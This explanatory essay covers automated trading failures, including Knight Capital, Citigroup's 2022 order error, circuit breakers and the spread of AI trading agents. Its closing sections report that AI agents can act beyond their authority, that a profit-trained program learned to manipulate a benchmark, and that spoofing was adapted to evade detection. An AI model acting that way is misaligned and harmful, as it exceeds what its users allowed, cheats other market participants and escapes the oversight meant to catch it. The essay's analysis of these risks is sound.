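Knight's managers more likely failed to recognize how much a fault in the router could cost than lacked a financial incentive to prevent one. The firm's own money was at risk, which gave it a much stronger reason to prevent such an error than the fine did. The fine was less than 3 percent of what the error had already cost.

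*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns against treating the SEC's order as an accident investigation. The SEC had to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. It did not have to find out why engineers had moved the counter, what had made them confident in the router, or why error messages went out as ordinary e-mails. Those answers would do more to help another firm avoid a similar accident than a list of Knight's failures.

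The essay also argues that hindsight makes the decisions look worse than they were. If a firm's controls count as "reasonably designed" until they fail, the phrase is of little use in judging their design. Every large system produces warnings that people ignore because most of them turn out to be harmless. Returning to the last working version, as Knight's technicians did, is a normal thing to try.

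This is a good defense of the technicians but a less convincing one of the firm's missing limits. The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010, so Knight could have known before it lost $460 million that regulators expected automatic limits. It already had one such limit, which could automatically shut down some of a trading group's strategies in response to losses. The October 2011 loss had also shown that the firm's systems could send mistaken quotes into the market.

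The essay's point about investigations is more convincing. In American aviation, one agency regulates airlines and another investigates accidents. Electronic trading had no separate investigative agency, so the public learned about Knight's failure mainly from a legal settlement. *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, also looks to the airline industry for lessons. It treats failures like Knight's as a natural consequence of changes in stock trading over the previous decade.

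### The rescue

Knight reported about $1.5 billion of equity at the end of June, roughly three times what it lost on August 1, so on paper it could absorb the loss. But it had only $365 million in cash, and it depended on short-term funding that lenders could withdraw from one day to the next. Customers began sending their orders elsewhere. Knight reported substantial doubt that it could have stayed in business without new money.

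On August 6, six investors, including the investment bank Jefferies and the trading firm Getco, put $400 million into Knight in return for preferred stock. They could exchange that stock for about 73 percent of the company at $1.50 a share. Knight's stock had closed at $10.33 on the day before the failure.

NYSE rules normally required a shareholder vote on a deal of this size. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had used an exception because its directors had decided that waiting for a vote would seriously endanger the firm. The existing owners lost control of most of the company within a week because of a fault in a program that handled small customer orders.

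Knight said that its brokerage subsidiaries had always met the legal minimum for capital. The SEC later wrote that the error had caused "significant net capital problems". The two statements may be compatible, since a firm can come close to a minimum without falling below it.

Some customers returned within days, but *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reports that August volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency firms, was 44 percent lower than in July. By the autumn, Knight reported that its share of American stock trading had largely recovered. It had made a small profit in the third quarter, excluding the loss and related write-downs.

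Knight agreed in December 2012 to merge with Getco, and the firms completed the deal on July 1, 2013, according to KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013). Holders of most Knight shares chose $3.75 a share in cash, a little over a third of the price before the failure.

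## Halts, price bands, order checks and cancelled trades

Knight had no automatic limit that could stop its router, so people had to look for the fault while the losses grew. Such limits can apply before an order leaves the firm or during trading on the exchange, and exchanges can cancel some trades afterward.

### Checks inside the firm

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that send orders to American exchanges for themselves or for customers. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), brokers must have checks reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker, not the customer, must control these checks. The examples below show how each check might apply to the manufacturer's $40 stock.

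| Check | An order it could stop |
|---|---|
| Size | A sale of 200,000 shares when the fund meant 20,000 |
| Price | An offer to buy at $400 |
| Duplicates | The same 300-share order, sent fifty times in a second |
| Credit or capital | Any order, however small, once the customer or broker has reached its total limit |

Size and price checks mainly limit the stakes of each decision, while the capital limit restricts the total. Knight's router sent orders of ordinary size, each of which would have passed a size check.

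The rule lets brokers set their own limits. A tight limit blocks legitimate orders, and a loose one lets large errors through. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists common failings in the 2026 edition of its *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set unreasonable capital limits for their trading desks, and some exempted certain types of order from their price checks. FINRA had reported much the same failings a year earlier.

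### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A mistake at Citigroup in London shows how several layers of checks can work on the same order. On May 2, 2022, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European stocks to offset part of a client's trade. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a stock index, each worth about $7,684, and prepared to sell a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

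The trader did check the total. But the system had no price data for the index and used a price of −1 instead, so the box displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen displayed the correct total.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the optional ones with one click. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

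| Stage | Stock orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original basket | – | – | $444 billion |
| Limits the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entering the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the Citigroup trader's basket. An execution algorithm was spreading the sale of the rest over the day, so most of it had not traded when the trader canceled it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of stock in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. An index of European stocks outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says the drop coincided with the sale, but does not estimate how much of it Citigroup caused.

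The desk monitoring Citigroup's own orders that morning was covering for colleagues on leave. Its staff did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. As the market fell, they phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, when a risk system showed a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one. Cancelling the orders took several attempts. A separate monitoring team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes later and followed up four hours after that.

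A limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion, but the bank had not introduced one in London. London's limit was $2 billion for each stock, which let hundreds of very large orders through. Another control stopped trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 percent from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that figure from 5 percent during the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

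The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). Together the fines were larger than the trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was a small fraction of its loss.

This error also suggests that automatic limits can be safer than human review. The trader looked at the total, the warnings and the final confirmation before any shares were sold, and missed the mistake each time. A fixed limit would have caught it, but people had to decide where to set that limit, and Citigroup's staff in London had not done so.

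### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) later examined ten firms that trade for their own account, including some small ones, and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade checks on orders. Many firms ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

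The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. At some firms, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions or had no written testing procedures. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required two firms to give formal assurances that they would improve.

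The review used the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. That is a reasonable way to find missing controls and unclear responsibilities, but it can't show how well the controls would work in a real failure. Knight's own review in 2011 had also concluded that its controls worked as intended.

### A price band for each stock

One firm's checks can't stop a price from collapsing when many firms sell at once or buyers leave. So after the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced price bands under a system called limit up-limit down. A stock can't trade outside its band, which is set around its average price over the previous five minutes.

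Suppose a large company's stock has averaged $50.00. For most of the day, the LULD Plan lets it trade within 5 percent of that average, between $47.50 and $52.50. A bid of $47.40 can appear on the screen, but nobody can sell to it. If the best offer drops to $47.50, traders have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw all the shares on offer at that price. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

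The band for most smaller companies is 10 percent, or $45.00 to $55.00 in this example. Large companies also get this wider band in the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is often heavy.

The band would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. Accenture had been trading at about $40, so its lower limit would have been around $38. But the bands move with the market, so a steady decline can stay within them. If the average drops to $49.00, the lower limit drops to $46.55. A stock that loses half a percent a minute stays within about 3 percent of its reference price, so it never triggers a pause, even though it loses about a quarter of its value in an hour.

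Pausing stocks one at a time can also interfere with arbitrage. A trader who wants to buy an underpriced exchange-traded fund and sell the stocks it holds needs prices for both. If the fund or some of the stocks are paused, the trade becomes risky, and the fund's price can drift away from the value of its holdings. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds on August 24, 2015. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning.

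Trading pauses can become very common when markets fall around the world. *The Trump Effect*, by the data company BMLL, reports more than 80,000 unscheduled auctions, its measure of pauses, on April 7, 2025, during a sell-off over new American tariffs. There had been fewer than 1,000 in January.

### Stopping the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker avoids part of this problem by stopping all American stocks and stock options together. Exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the Brady report on the 1987 crash called for them. The current version compares the S&P 500 with its previous close once a second.

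| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 percent | Another 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20 percent | Trading ends for the day |

These levels date from 2012, and the SEC made the rule permanent in March 2022. Earlier versions had been too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes their history. The American exchanges and FINRA wrote it with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

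The first circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points. In 1988 the lower trigger, 250 points, was a fall of 12 percent. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was only 4.5 percent. When the Dow fell that far that month, the market halted for half an hour, reopened, dropped another 200 points and closed early. SEC staff found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified stopping trading.

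In 1998 the exchanges raised the first trigger to 10 percent. The Dow fell about 9 percent in the Flash Crash, which was not enough to halt trading, and the trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m. On August 24, 2015, the S&P 500 fell by less than 6 percent, so the market stayed open while trading paused in hundreds of individual stocks and funds.

The present circuit breakers first stopped trading in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. They did so four times in eight trading days.

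| Day in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices quickly became less erratic. Prices fell further after every halt, but a circuit breaker is meant to give buyers time to return and can't remove the reason for selling.

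There is good evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that it improved the outcome. Nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt, and prices might have become less erratic anyway because the first rush of orders after the open was over. The group was also judging rules that its own members ran.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell later. If enough traders do this, they cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. A committee advising the SEC raised this concern in 2016, after selling in China appeared to intensify as the market approached a 7 percent limit. The committee suggested raising the first American trigger to 10 percent.

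The March 2020 data do not support the worry that traders rush to trade before a halt. The working group notes that the S&P 500 fell 6.1 percent on March 11 without reaching the 7 percent threshold for a halt, and that on March 16 it stopped short of the next threshold, 13 percent, but two such cases are weak evidence. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' global trade association, found from detailed records of trades and quotes that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. This is a more direct test, but traders had little time to rush on the first three days, when the halt came within six minutes of the open, and on March 16 after only one second.

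The length of the halt may matter. Being unable to trade for 15 minutes is less frightening than being unable to trade overnight. In 1997 the second trigger closed the market for the rest of the day, and some people thought at the time that the prospect of this had encouraged selling after the first halt. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, which would also end the day's trading, because the market has never come close enough to test it.

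South Korea has provided many more cases in 2026. When stock index futures there move 5 percent and stay there for a minute, a "sidecar" suspends program-trading orders in that direction for five minutes. Other investors can keep trading. The main market, the KOSPI, had 49 of these suspensions by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, according to Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

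If the KOSPI falls 8 percent, all trading stops for 20 minutes. Further triggers apply at 15 and 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On July 28 and 29, the market kept falling after a sidecar and triggered the full halt. On November 6, trading stopped three minutes after the open in the exchange's tenth full halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

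Critics quoted in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) argue that orders pile up during a sidecar and arrive all at once afterward, and that traders may hurry to sell before one starts. They offer no trading data to support this. The two days in July don't prove it either, because full halts happen on the days with the heaviest selling. Those days do show that suspending program trading for five minutes did not stop the declines. The United States introduced a sidecar in 1988 and dropped it in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price.

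### Who gets their money back

Exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly wrong. After the Flash Crash, they canceled trades priced at least 60 percent above or below the stock's 2:40 p.m. level. Suppose a stock was at $40 at 2:40 and soon returned there. An investor whose stop-loss order sold 100 shares at $15 would have gotten the shares back. If the order had sold them at $17, the trade would have stood, and the investor would have been $2,300 worse off than if they had kept the shares.

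Canceling a trade can hurt the other side. Whoever bought the 100 shares at $15 may have resold them at $39, expecting a profit of $2,400. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the resale, so the buyer owes 100 shares. Replacing them at $40 turns the profit into a loss of $100. Traders who expect this have a reason not to buy when a price collapses, which is when buyers are most needed. Exchanges announced the 60 percent cutoff only after the crash, so nobody could have known it while trading.

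The SEC approved more specific rules later in 2010. For an isolated mistake in a $40 stock, an exchange could consider canceling a sale once the price was 5 percent too low, at $38. In an event that involved 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30 percent, or $28. Knight's router traded in 154 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied. Harley-Davidson's 12 percent fall was well short of it, and exchanges canceled trades in only six of the 154 stocks.

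This made it harder to cancel the trades from a mass failure than those from a single mistake. The difference makes sense, because canceling millions of trades would disrupt the plans of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and it gives firms a stronger reason to prevent large errors. But an error repeated across the market could be irreversible even though an exchange might have canceled the same error in one stock.

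Markets can also treat similar trades differently. In March 2020, options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades reported after the market-wide halts had begun. At the CME, staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard about each halt on a conference call, a process that took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, and the CME canceled none of them.

When exchanges let a trade stand, the firm that made it can reverse it at the market price. Citigroup lost about 3.4 percent of the value of the stock it sold by mistake, roughly half Knight's rate. Citigroup could easily afford the loss, while Knight needed a rescue.

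Other investors can't always undo the effects of a mistaken order. Someone whose stop-loss order sold European stocks during the drop on May 2, 2022, may have had to pay more to buy them back minutes later. Citigroup's $48 million loss does not include such costs.

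## Why trading was automated in this order

Exchanges added most of these safeguards only after something went wrong, and they rarely cited safety as the reason for automating one job before another. The SEC's 1989 list of causes, headed by rising trading volume, supports the claim that machines took over the decisions that came too often or too fast for people. But those causes applied to the whole market, so they can't explain why some jobs were automated decades before others.

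### Where people could not keep up

The claim is best supported where people were visibly struggling to keep up. NYSE clerks could barely type quotes fast enough in 2003, and Nasdaq dealers lost money to day traders because the dealers could not watch all their stocks. The 1987 crash also pushed the NYSE to automate. According to the SEC Historical Society, the whole floor used electronic order books within 18 months of the crash, which helped specialists keep up with volume. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the hardest problems to fix after the crash were where machines handed work to people, because human capacity is harder to expand.

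These cases also fit the stakes-first rule, since each quote or small order had low stakes. Lists of orders are a better test because a single list could involve a lot of money. By 1989 a firm could send the NYSE floor a list of 500 orders of up to 2,099 shares each, worth up to about $42 million in total at $40 a share.

The Office of Technology Assessment described this kind of trading as almost prohibitively cumbersome and expensive without computers. As the claim predicts, a machine took over a high-stakes job because people were too slow, but it only delivered the orders. A person decided to send the list, and people on the floor still made nearly all the trades.

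No regulator appears to have estimated in advance how much harm the failure of such a system could do to the whole market. As late as 1990, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the economic consequences of a complete market collapse had "never been calculated". When the SEC compared automatic and manual execution in 1989, it considered what a single customer would gain or lose.

Stakes may still have played a part. Someone who applied the stakes-first rule to each order separately would have approved the same systems without ever doing the calculation.

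### Why small orders went first

Cost alone could explain why DOT began with orders of 100 shares. A floor broker had to walk to the same post for a small order as for a large one. If the work cost $8, that was 8 cents a share on an order of 100 shares and less than a tenth of a cent on an order of 10,000. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, small orders became relatively more expensive to handle and less attractive to brokers after fixed commissions ended in 1975.

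The limits on automatic execution are harder to explain by cost. By 1989 DOT carried market orders of up to 30,099 shares, worth about $1.2 million at $40 a share. But the exchange guaranteed a trade within three minutes only for orders of up to 2,099 shares, or about $84,000. It already carried the larger orders by machine, so it could have saved more labor by completing them automatically too. The Chicago options exchange limited automatic trades to ten contracts, and London also allowed them only for small orders.

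In most of these systems, a dealer had to take the other side of whatever the machine executed. A size limit capped what the dealer could lose on one trade, so low stakes for the dealer were probably a reason to automate small trades first, and not just a by-product of cost. The limit did not cap the total across many trades.

Large block trades are limited evidence on whether stakes or workload determined what was automated first. The NYSE had about nine a day in 1961 and more than 3,100 a day by 1990, when they accounted for over 45 percent of the shares traded. Yet the SEC found in 1989 that the only automated systems developed specifically for block trading were ones that advertised orders. High stakes could explain this, but so could workload, because 3,100 blocks a day is fewer than two for each stock on the exchange, which people could still handle.

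Large investors may have preferred to deal with people. Since 1969 they had been able to trade with one another on Instinet, a private electronic network, but in 1988 it handled less than 3 percent of share volume in the stocks it covered. On Toronto's electronic system, a broker selling 25,000 shares could display them 5,000 at a time. Other firms learned to recognize these orders and often phoned the broker to negotiate for the rest.

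### Protecting the members

Several exchanges automated their less active stocks first, so workload alone does not explain the order. Toronto's system, introduced in 1977, covered about half the exchange's listed stocks by 1989 but only 20 percent of the shares traded. Paris adopted the same system for all but its 15 most active stocks. Tokyo kept its 150 busiest stocks out of its automatic system.

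Members of an exchange earn most from busy stocks, so they had a reason to keep those for themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that American markets had designed their systems mainly to protect their competitive position, the role of their existing market makers and their traditional ways of trading. The exchanges may also have been cautious about trying new machines on their most important stocks. That would be a decision based on the stakes for the whole market, and the figures are consistent with either that motive or self-interest.

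American futures exchanges are a clearer case of resistance to automation. Index futures suited machine trading because the contracts were identical and heavily traded. Yet in 1990 people still traded them by shouting in a pit, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the pits could handle much more growth. The Chicago exchanges were about to introduce an electronic system called GLOBEX, but only for the hours when the pits were closed. By 2010 the most important index future, the E-mini, traded only electronically.

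Automating odd lots on the NYSE and after-hours futures trading carried low stakes and did not threaten the income of anyone with much influence over the exchanges. Threats to that income explain the delays in automating other trading better than speed or volume does. One such delay was the fourteen years that Thomas Peterffy's options firm waited for an American exchange where its quoting program could trade by itself.

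Regulators mostly weakened these protections without choosing which job to automate next. In 1975 Congress told the SEC to promote competition between markets but left the design of the technology to the markets. The SEC Historical Society describes steady SEC pressure on the NYSE in the following years. The order handling rules of 1997 and Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, then made it much harder to compete using slow, manual prices.

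### The same bond with less trading

US government bonds provide a test in which trading volume changes while the product stays the same. The Treasury regularly issues new notes, which are bonds that last two to ten years. Dealers trade the newest note of each length heavily and call it "on the run". When the next one arrives, the old note goes "off the run" and its trading volume drops by more than 90 percent, even though it is still a promise by the same government to make the same payments.

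Barclay, Hendershott and Kotz (2003), in *Automation versus Intermediation*, used this change to study how dealers traded with one another in 2001 and 2002. Dealers could use an electronic system or pay more for a "voice broker", who searched by telephone for someone to take the other side of a trade. Electronic systems handled about 81 percent of trading in the newest notes but only 12 percent in older ones. The electronic share fell as soon as a note went off the run. Even after allowing for trade size, price swings and other conditions, the economists found that going off the run reduced the electronic share by 40 to 55 percentage points.

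The notes had not become riskier, so the stakes of a trade can't explain such a large change. Dealers went back to people when there was less trading, so volume clearly mattered, but not because it overwhelmed people.

An electronic system can match only orders that somebody has entered. Suppose a dealer wants to sell $100 million of an old note. Displaying the whole order would warn other dealers, who might lower their bids. A voice broker can ask a few likely buyers how much they want and reveal the full size only to someone who could take it. The dealer could sell a more actively traded note in pieces on a screen, without a broker.

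Dealers were also more likely to use the telephone for large trades. This fits the stakes-first rule, but large trades are also harder to match. Both methods already existed in 2001, so the study shows which trades dealers preferred to automate but not how the systems came to be built. It is still better evidence for the role of volume than the SEC's list of causes, because it compares the same product before and after a sudden change.

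### How other markets compare

Trading is easier to automate when products are standardized, but standardization can't be enough by itself, because the Treasury notes were just as standardized after they went off the run. Corporate bonds lack both standardization and frequent trading. A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds with different lengths and terms, many of which rarely trade.

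Currencies are more liquid than bonds, and more of their trading is electronic, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). Its figures show that 59 percent of currency trading was electronic in April 2025, almost the same as three years earlier. People still used the telephone for large trades that might move the price and for contracts with unusual terms. The Full FX's *A More Electronic FX Market?* puts voice trading directly with a dealer at 25 percent of the total.

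| Market | Date | Electronic or automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks listed on the NYSE | 1989 | 7 percent of shares |
| Toronto stocks | 1989 | About 20 percent of shares |
| Currency trading between banks | 1989 | 30 to 40 percent, through one company's terminals |
| American index futures | 1990 | None |
| Newest Treasury notes, between dealers | 2001–02 | 81 percent |
| Older Treasury notes, between dealers | 2001–02 | 12 percent |
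| Currencies, all types of trade | April 2025 | 59 percent |

These figures measure different things. In 1989, two people still negotiated each currency trade in writing, using the terminals instead of the telephone. In the Treasury market, the electronic systems matched the orders themselves.

The currency market also gives reason to doubt that every trade will eventually become electronic. Its daily volume grew by more than a quarter between April 2022 and April 2025, to $9.5 trillion, but the electronic share did not rise, so more trading does not always lead to more automation.

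### Scoring the jobs

Tomašev and colleagues argue that people need less trust to delegate a task when they can easily verify the result. This table compares three of the jobs that machines took over by how easily people could verify the results, how high the stakes were, and how reversible the outcomes were.

| | Routing | Quoting | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of one decision | Low: Knight lost about $115 on an average unwanted trade | Low: a typical race over a stale quote in London was worth about £2 | Low for one piece of a sale, high for the settings that control all of it |
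| Stakes of the whole system | High: Knight lost over $460 million | High: some stocks traded at a penny when ordinary quotes disappeared | High: one algorithm sold $4.1 billion of futures in 2010 |
| Verifiability | High: a program can count shares and compare prices | Medium: a loss may be bad luck | Medium: nobody can observe the price a slower sale would have brought |
| Reversibility | Easy for one order, hard for millions | Easy until somebody trades on the quote | Easy for the unsold part, costly for the rest |
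| Main reasons for automating | Volume and cost | Speed, then narrow spreads | Cost, and hiding a large sale |

Routing scores best, and exchanges automated it first. If the table left out system-wide stakes, the stakes-first rule would predict the early history quite well. Quick feedback also helped, because firms could test and correct programs much faster when each trade produced a result within seconds.

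Speed and volume explain the automation of quoting better than the automation of order execution. A market maker with slow quotes lost money to faster traders, but the mutual fund company whose large futures sale preceded the May 2010 flash crash could have managed that sale by hand.

The claim is therefore too strong as a rule for the whole industry. Volume and speed created much of the demand for machines, while the stakes of individual trades helped limit what machines could complete alone. Members' interests often determined how long each change took. The missing consideration was how much damage a failure could do across the whole system.

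### What the NYSE lost when its floor closed

By 2020 the NYSE was the only American exchange that still had a trading floor for stocks. It closed the floor on March 23, 2020, because of the coronavirus pandemic, and continued trading electronically. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) dates the reopening to May 26.

The closure gave economists an unusual chance to measure what floor traders still contributed. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared changes in the affected stocks with changes in a control group over the same period, to remove the effect of market news that hit both groups equally. Without the floor, the affected stocks had wider spreads and larger pricing errors, which are temporary gaps between a stock's price and its underlying value.

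Pricing errors increased by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch worked. A typical error of 10 cents would grow to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. Roesch and his coauthors give two reasons why people helped. Floor traders could share information in person that electronic systems did not carry, and clients could give a broker some discretion over when and how to trade.

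March 2020 was chaotic, so a comparison with other stocks may not remove every effect of the pandemic. The economists also examined two partial reopenings of the floor, which makes a coincidence less likely. The effect still seems small compared with the fall in trading costs over the previous decades.

The NYSE's own study also favored the floor. It found that floor traders narrowed spreads, especially near the close, and saved investors millions of dollars a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (2020). The exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the NYSE did not lose a significant share of trading while the floor was closed, so customers apparently did not value the floor enough to move their orders elsewhere.

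People still handle many large or unusual trades, and they choose the settings and limits of trading programs. At investment firms, they also generally decide what to own. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, reports that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The traders have a stake in that prediction, but large investors' long preference for trading by telephone gives it some support.

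### Agents that choose the trades

Small investors have begun to delegate even the choice of investment to AI agents. These agents, built on language models, can read an instruction in ordinary English, look up information and place an order. According to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase opened customers' accounts to such agents in June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital followed. The article also cites a warning from FINRA that agents can act beyond their authority.

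In late September 2026, the broker Robinhood began offering agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes how a customer can pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model and tell it to buy $200 of Ford stock, or to check the market every morning and trade under certain conditions. The agent has its own account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time and choose whether it must ask before each trade.

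More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Robinhood said agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day per account, so the figure may include requests for information as well as trades.

People use these agents more for convenience than for speed. A customer can easily buy $200 of stock in person, and a program that checks the market once a morning doesn't need to be fast. The amounts are often small, which fits the stakes-first rule. But people delegate these decisions even though they are hard to verify, since an investor may need years to find out whether a stock was a good choice.

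The best evidence on how such agents behave comes from a company that ran two large groups of them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) first describes 3,505 accounts that customers had funded with real cryptocurrency. The same language model ran every account and chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. Customers wrote instructions and set five sliders for things like risk and trade size. The agents could trade only twelve "memecoins", cryptocurrencies based mainly on jokes and popularity.

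On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within one hour. During the 21-day trial, the researchers counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. Agents could therefore crowd into the same trade without acting in microseconds. But memecoin buyers often follow one another, and the trial had no group of people trading under the same conditions, so the results don't show how much of the crowding came from the shared model.

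Only 16 percent of accounts made a profit, but the contest charged 2.3 percent on each trade and periodically eliminated the weakest coin, so it would have been hard for anyone to make money.

The second group traded mostly with pretend money at real prices from June to August 2026. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41 percent of completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a sample of small traders on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may have overrepresented successful traders.

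Its agents also paid little attention to how much prices were moving. In calm and volatile markets alike, they typically took positions worth five times the money they had put up, so a 20 percent move against them would wipe out the deposit. Forced closures ended 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest conditions and 4.3 percent in the most volatile. For the simulated accounts, the researchers' own simulator forced closures roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have.

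The researchers tried telling the model to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents stated this distance in 45 percent of their decisions to open a position, but still chose the same size of trade. Of the positions where they stated it, 5.8 percent ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. The calculation probably did not cause the losses, since agents with more aggressive strategies were more likely to state it. But it did not prevent them, and Barton and colleagues concluded that the fix had to be a control on the order itself. Knight's missing limit and Citigroup's ignored warnings also support that conclusion.

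### Lessons that AI researchers have drawn

AI researchers often use the Flash Crash to show how automated systems can fail together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe it as an unexpected feedback loop among trading programs. They argue that competition forces such programs to act much faster than the people overseeing them, so people have less chance to react when something goes wrong. They expect more failures of this kind as fast AI agents become common.

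This describes high-frequency firms well, but the program that sold $4.1 billion of futures was not competing on speed, and its owner had time to slow it down. Hammond and colleagues also attribute the day's huge trading volume to high-frequency algorithms, although those firms' share of E-mini volume fell that day.

Hammond and colleagues argue that if a handful of AI models make decisions for millions of apparently different agents, many of those agents could respond to the same signal in the same way. Portfolio insurers did something similar in 1987, and their trading was slow by modern standards. Robinhood's customers can now choose from only a few models, although their instructions and holdings differ.

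The researchers suggest that regulators could require pauses, or a return to an earlier strategy, when a system's behavior crosses a set threshold. Exchanges have had some success with pauses. Returning to an earlier version is riskier, as Knight's technicians found when they tried it in 2012.

The programs of 2010 also followed fairly fixed rules. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that these were algorithms rather than AI agents, and predicts that agents would find more flexible ways to exploit an unstable market, or destabilize it on purpose. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations that make this plausible. In one, a program trained only to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. In another, researchers adapted spoofing to evade detection, which made it less effective. Neither result shows how often agents would do this in a real market with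 penalties for manipulation.

Stock markets also have protections that many other uses of AI lack. An exchange can stop everyone from trading, cancel some trades and identify the firm behind an order. Much of the harm is financial, so one party can compensate another. In 2010, most prices recovered within half an hour, so the roughly $1 trillion fall in market value that Hammond and colleagues cite was mostly temporary.

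An AI agent that deletes records or sends private information to a stranger may do harm that nobody can undo. Such agents can also be harder to stop, as *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains. One organization can control all the agents it runs itself, and several organizations can agree on common rules for a shared system, much as brokers do on an exchange. On the open internet, agents from unknown owners may interact with no central authority, so nobody can call a halt.
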